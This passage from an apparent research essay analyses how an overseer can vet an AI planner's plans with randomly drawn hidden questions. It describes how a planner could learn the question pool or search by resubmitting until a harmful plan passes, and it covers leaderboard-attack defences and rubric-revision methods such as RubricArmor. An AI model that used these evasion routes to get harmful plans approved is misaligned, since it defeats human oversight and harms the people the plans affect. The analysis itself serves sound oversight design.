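The overseer would still need fewer random questions if the planner were averse to risk. In the earlier example with 100 kinds of harm, a harmful plan was worth 100 if it passed, and the overseer needed 16 random questions to make a risk-neutral planner prefer a harmless plan worth 85. A planner that valued outcomes by their square roots would switch after 8. If the harmless plan were worth only 50, the number would fall from 51 to 30. The overseer would need more questions for a planner that liked risk than for a neutral one, and it may not know which kind it faces.

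### Costly effort and slow learning

Lazear's case for announcing what an exam will cover depends on some students finding it hard to study. A planner may be able to easily test a plan against 100,000 questions, which makes it more like the students who learn easily. This favours keeping secret which questions will be drawn.

A planner's larger loss is the value it gives up by choosing a harmless plan. If every plan that would satisfy the whole pool of questions is nearly worthless by the planner's own objective, then the planner, like a student who finds studying hard, will do better to gamble on which questions are drawn.

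Drivers and vendors also had to learn the pattern of checks by running into them. Until they learned it, the predictable checks had some effect, and in Rajasthan they even deterred people from a road that the police weren't watching. A planner that has read the fixed list has nothing left to learn and no reason to account for questions that aren't on it. Predictable checks should therefore work less well against such a planner than they did against people, which strengthens the case for drawing the questions at random.

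In Chile, the inspectors' schedule could also include any market where a vendor might sell hake, because vendors were allowed to sell only at organized markets and the researchers had mapped every one in the trial area before September. Random questioning of a plan may lack this advantage, since the overseer's pool of questions covers only harms that somebody has thought of, and a planner can choose a harm outside it.

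## What happens over many reviews, as planner and overseer both learn?

Each review gives the planner another chance to have a harmful plan approved, and the planner learns something about the questions from each verdict. The overseer learns too, because it can add a question about a harm that got through.

Suppose the overseer draws 10 questions at random from a pool of 100 for each review, and the planner sees them. Each question has a 90% chance of being left out of a given review, so after *r* reviews an average of 100 × 0.9^*r* questions are still unseen. About 35 remain after 10 reviews, 12 after 20 and fewer than one after 44. By then the planner knows nearly the whole pool. It still can't predict the next draw, so a harm that only one question reveals has a 10% chance of detection. But it can check every harm against the pool before submitting a plan, and choose one that no question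 reveals.

The planner can also learn from verdicts alone. Suppose the overseer uses the same hidden list for every review, and the list covers 99 of the 100 kinds of harm that would suit the planner. If the planner tries them in random order, one per submission, it needs 50.5 submissions on average to find the one the list misses. Revising and resubmitting is therefore a form of search, with the overseer testing each plan. The planner can also use a rejected plan to choose what to try next, because a slightly different plan may keep what made the first one valuable, as in Arbital's account of the nearest unblocked strategy.

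Drawing new questions for every submission doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example, 461 random questions missed a harm 1% of the time. If the planner submits 100 plans with that harm, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. To hold the risk over *R* submissions to *d*, when a share *p* of the pool reveals the harm, the overseer needs

*k* ≈ (ln *R* + ln(1/*d*)) / *p*

questions per review, or about 921 for 100 submissions. This is the formula for a fixed list, with the number of plans submitted in place of the number considered. The overseer gains a lot from that substitution as long as submissions are limited, since a planner may consider a billion plans but submit only a few.

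### Reusing a hidden test

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar leak. They score models on a hidden test set, a collection of examples whose answers the developers can't see. The score is a fair estimate of how a model will do on new examples if nothing about the test set influenced the model. Once developers adjust a model in response to its score and resubmit it, the score can rise merely because the model suits those particular examples.

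*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random submissions, the majority vote should match about 61% of the hidden answers but only 50% of any others. Under this attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

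Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder mechanism*, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin of 0.1 only about ten times, so even a long series of submissions reveals little information. They prove that, for *k* submissions and *n* hidden examples, the reported best score very probably stays within a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the true best score. By their bound, 38,000 examples are enough to keep the error within 0.15 with 99% confidence after 1,000 submissions, and 62,000 are enough after a million.

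The guarantee holds however cleverly participants choose their submissions, but it requires the hidden examples to be independent draws from the population that defines the true score. It covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. The simplest version, which tracks each participant separately, also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound for the Ladder in which the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, apart from logarithmic factors.

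*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes *Thresholdout*, a method for protecting a hidden dataset that a researcher uses to check many findings. It compares each finding's value on the researcher's own data with its value on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the value from the researcher's data, which reveals only that the finding held up. If they differ, it returns the hidden value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

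Thresholdout can accurately answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of findings that fail to hold up stays within the budget. The budget has to grow more slowly than the square of the hidden set's size. The hidden examples must again be independent draws from one population, and each query must be for the average of a quantity between 0 and 1.

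Both methods withhold information, and *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) shows why some such restriction is necessary. It considers a system that holds a hidden sample of *n* examples from a population and must accurately answer every query about the population's averages. The system can answer exponentially many queries if they are fixed in advance, but no efficient system can stay accurate for about *n*³ queries if each may depend on earlier answers. In the proof, a questioner who knows the population but not the sample works out almost all the hidden examples from the answers, using about *n*² queries for each.

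The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them. It also assumes that the number of attributes in each example grows faster than the logarithm of *n*. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowers the limit to about *n*² queries, which is nearly the best possible because efficient methods can already answer about that many.

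Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than these results allow. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a study in which Recht and colleagues built new versions of established test sets. Models scored lower on the new versions, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes this partly to models trained for the same benchmark tending to make similar predictions, which leaves less chance variation to exploit. But a planner might try to extract the hidden answers, which most of the models' developers weren't doing.

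### From hidden tests to hidden questions

An overseer can treat a hidden list as a random sample from the question pool, much like a test set. But the leaderboard results are about average scores, while whether a plan passes can depend on a single answer. Suppose a plan would get acceptable answers to 99,999 of the 100,000 questions in a pool, and the answer to the remaining question would show that a clinic loses power. A leaderboard score of 100% would be off by only 0.001 percentage points, but an overseer who relied on it would approve a plan that cuts the clinic's power. If no question in the pool mentions the clinic, the plan gets a perfect score on both the sample and the pool, so protecting the sample does not help.

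One step in the proofs carries over better. Dwork and colleagues count the histories of answers that a researcher could have seen. If a planner's earlier verdicts could have come out in *H* different ways, its next plan is one of at most *H* plans, one for each history. If a randomly drawn hidden list would miss the harm in any given one of these plans with probability at most *β*, the chance that the next plan gets a harm past the list is at most *H* × *β*. The overseer can cancel the factor *H* by adding ln(*H*)/*p* questions to the list.

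The table shows this for a planner's hundredth plan and for harms that 1% of the questions in the pool would reveal. The extra questions are in addition to the 461 that keep the risk at 1% without feedback.

| Feedback on the first 99 plans | Possible histories | Extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| All rejected, no reasons given | 1 | 0 |
| At most 3 passed, no reasons given | about 162,000 | about 1,200 |
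| All rejected, one of ten topics named each time | 10⁹⁹ | about 22,800 |

These numbers of questions are sufficient, but fewer might be enough. Covering all 100 plans instead of only the last adds 461 questions to every row. The first row needs no extra questions because a planner that is told only "rejected" could have written the whole series of plans in advance.

### Slowing the leak

The table strongly supports reporting only whether a plan passed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds a similar problem in benchmarks that report several criteria. Over a certain range, the penalty for allowing adaptive submissions grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The drawback of reporting only pass or fail is that a planner whose plan is good except for one fixable flaw has to guess what to change. An overseer could instead explain the rejection and then stop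 relying on the secrecy of the questions involved.

A cap on resubmissions also helps. With the hidden list that covers 99 of 100 kinds of harm, a planner limited to five plans finds the uncovered kind only 5% of the time. The overseer should apply one cap to all copies of a planner, for the same reason that competitions forbid multiple accounts.

If the overseer also retires every question after one use, the planner never faces a question it has seen before. But a pool of 100 questions lasts only ten reviews if each review uses 10. Replacing only some of the used questions after each review takes less work than replacing them all. Replacing five per review keeps about half the pool unseen in the long run, and replacing one keeps about 10% unseen.

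The overseer can retire used questions by moving them to a known list that applies to every plan, since a question still blocks the harm it reveals even when the planner knows it. If the overseer instead stopped asking the only question about groundwater, the planner would know that no question covered groundwater.

Some questions should stay out of training. If developers train a planner on the results of reviews, it can learn what earns a good review without seeing the questions, as the medical model in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment learned from its scores. Rubric Dropout doesn't prevent this, because a criterion dropped at one step returns at others. Kaggle keeps part of each test set for a private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking after the competition ends. An overseer can likewise reserve questions for a last check. If the planner fails that check and its developers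 retrain it until it passes, the reserved questions have become part of training, and the overseer needs new ones.

### Rewriting the criteria during training

None of these measures adds a question about a harm that nobody had thought of. Researchers have built systems that add criteria as they find new problems, but so far only to grade language models' answers, not to vet plans.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with rubrics that people wrote for each prompt. At every training step, their system does the following:

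1. The model in training writes eight answers to a prompt, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the original model or the version from the previous step.
2. Another language model compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria with weights, and merges duplicates. About eight criteria remain.
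4. A judge grades the answers on the old and new criteria together, and training uses those scores.

The new criteria can target habits that emerge only during training, such as self-praise. The system also produced criteria against listing too many things, which would penalize the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the new criteria. The table shows results in percent on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a model's answers to general instructions with those of another model, and GPQA tests difficult science questions. The control was the version from the previous step.

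| | Before training | Human-written rubrics only | New criteria added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, wins | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, wins adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, wins | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA, correct answers | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |

The 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points after adjustment for length. With the human-written rubrics alone, the adjusted score didn't improve, so most of that model's apparent progress seems to have come from writing longer answers. The new criteria therefore have a real but modest advantage. Adding more criteria was not enough by itself, since a fixed set of general requirements lowered the AlpacaEval score from 46.4 to 44.4.

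In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revise the rubrics used to train a model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searches for material on each prompt and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. At each training step, this language model reads several new answers and the sources retrieved for them. It then writes positive criteria for strengths or facts the rubric didn't cover, and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate.

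To keep the rubric short, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. Of the rest, it keeps only those whose scores vary most. Training without these evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

The rubric writer's initial knowledge mattered about as much. In a shorter experiment by Shao and colleagues with fixed rubrics, the model scored 54.7 before training. After training, it averaged 56.7 with criteria based on a web search, 55.6 with criteria written without one, and 54.8 with a single general rubric.

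### Repairing the criteria before training

Both systems wait for the model to produce a flawed answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for flaws before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, has a language model write a first rubric and then alternates between attack and repair:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect, and names the defect.
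2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric.
4. The grader confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer confirms that the revision detects the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

This continues for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The first rubric covered only the capital, so the answer got full marks until the repair added a check on the continent.

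Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The unrevised rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 70.11% of the time, counting ties as half, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.09% of the time. The best competing method reached 73.97%. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer that had them, accuracy was 71.69%. The repairs mostly made existing criteria more precise instead of adding new ones. In one collection of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

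When the rubrics were then used to train three small models, RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate, it beat unrevised rubrics by 6.2 points for the weakest model, 3.4 for the next and 0.7 for the strongest. With only three models, that trend may be a coincidence.

AI assistants could propose questions for an overseer in the same way, since language models wrote the new criteria in all three systems.

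### Harms that nobody notices

The main objection to relying on revision is that overseers revise their questions only after someone notices a failure. If a harm is invisible, delayed or irreversible, they may never add a question about it, or may add it too late.

In the two systems that revise criteria during training, an invisible harm can go unpenalized if every answer shares it. Rezaei and colleagues instruct their model to base every new criterion on a difference between answers, so a shared flaw can't produce one. In DR Tulu, the model may write a criterion against a shared flaw, but the system deletes the criterion because every answer fails it equally.

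The same rule would be dangerous for rare harms. If one plan in 1,000 causes a certain harm and the overseer compares eight plans at a time, all eight are free of it 99.2% of the time, so the rule would soon drop the question about that harm. DR Tulu's rule makes sense for training, where a criterion that every answer meets provides no signal, but an overseer should keep asking about a grave harm even if no plan has caused it yet. The overseer could do this by keeping some questions permanently, as DR Tulu does with its first set of criteria.

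When a plan's harm takes years to appear, the overseer can approve more harmful plans before learning anything. Suppose a government approves one plan a week, one plan in 50 drains groundwater, and the wells run dry five years after such a plan begins. On average, the first such plan is the 50th, and the government approves another 260 before the first well fails. By then, about six of the approved plans drain groundwater. Adding a question about groundwater can stop later plans of this kind, but not the ones already under way.

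Some harms can't be undone even when people notice them quickly, as with the fusion generator. The commenter who expected people to keep learning from accidents was right about many technologies, but people can learn this way only from accidents they can see and survive.

Revision also changes which harms are left. Suppose people notice one kind of harm half the time and another kind 1% of the time, and add a question each time they notice one. After ten cases of each, the chance that the list has a question about the first kind is 99.9%, and about the second, 10%. A planner that searches for plans that pass will then mostly find plans with the second kind of harm. The number of failures may fall sharply, but an overseer who counts only noticed failures will think the list is better than it is.

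### Finding failures by simulation

One reply to this objection is that adversarial search can find failures in advance. An attacker could look for a plan that passes the current list of questions but causes harm in simulation, and the overseer could then add a question that exposes it. The SmartVault's predictor already forecasts what plans will do, so the overseer can learn about a failure without waiting five years for a well to run dry or letting a bomb go off. RubricArmor offers some evidence that this can work. Its attacks exposed defects in rubrics before training, and the repaired rubrics led to better models.

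The judge in RubricArmor only has to confirm a defect that the attacker has pointed out in an answer, which is easier than finding one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can still end up in the rubric. An overseer with an honest reporter could check the attacker's claims more reliably. If the attacker claimed that a plan would drain the groundwater in 30 years, the overseer could ask the reporter and get a truthful answer.

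But someone still has to recognize the harm. An attacker could propose an advertisement that makes its viewer devote their life to paperclips, and an overseer who saw the simulated result might reasonably conclude that the viewer had changed their mind. A simulation also can't reveal a harm that depends on something its model leaves out. This limit goes away only if we assume that the planner's forecasts are right.

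The existing evidence comes from much easier cases. The defects in RubricArmor were errors in written answers, which a judge could confirm by reading, and Yang and colleagues did not test delayed or irreversible harms. Accuracy levelled off after the first few rounds as fewer attacks succeeded, but the repaired rubrics still failed to favour the better answer in more than a fifth of the comparisons. The grader may have caused some of those errors. Even so, an attacker may stop finding defects only because it has reached the limit of its ability.

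The attacker also has to test more plans than the planner will consider over all its reviews. Suppose only one kind of harmful plan still passes, and it makes up one in 100 billion of the plans the planner might generate, as in the earlier example of a longer list. An attacker that tests a billion random plans will probably miss it, and the list will look complete. But a planner that considers a billion plans in each of 100 reviews has a 63% chance of finding it. To have a 99% chance of finding it first, the attacker would have to test about 460 billion plans, more than four times as many as the planner considers in all 100 reviews.
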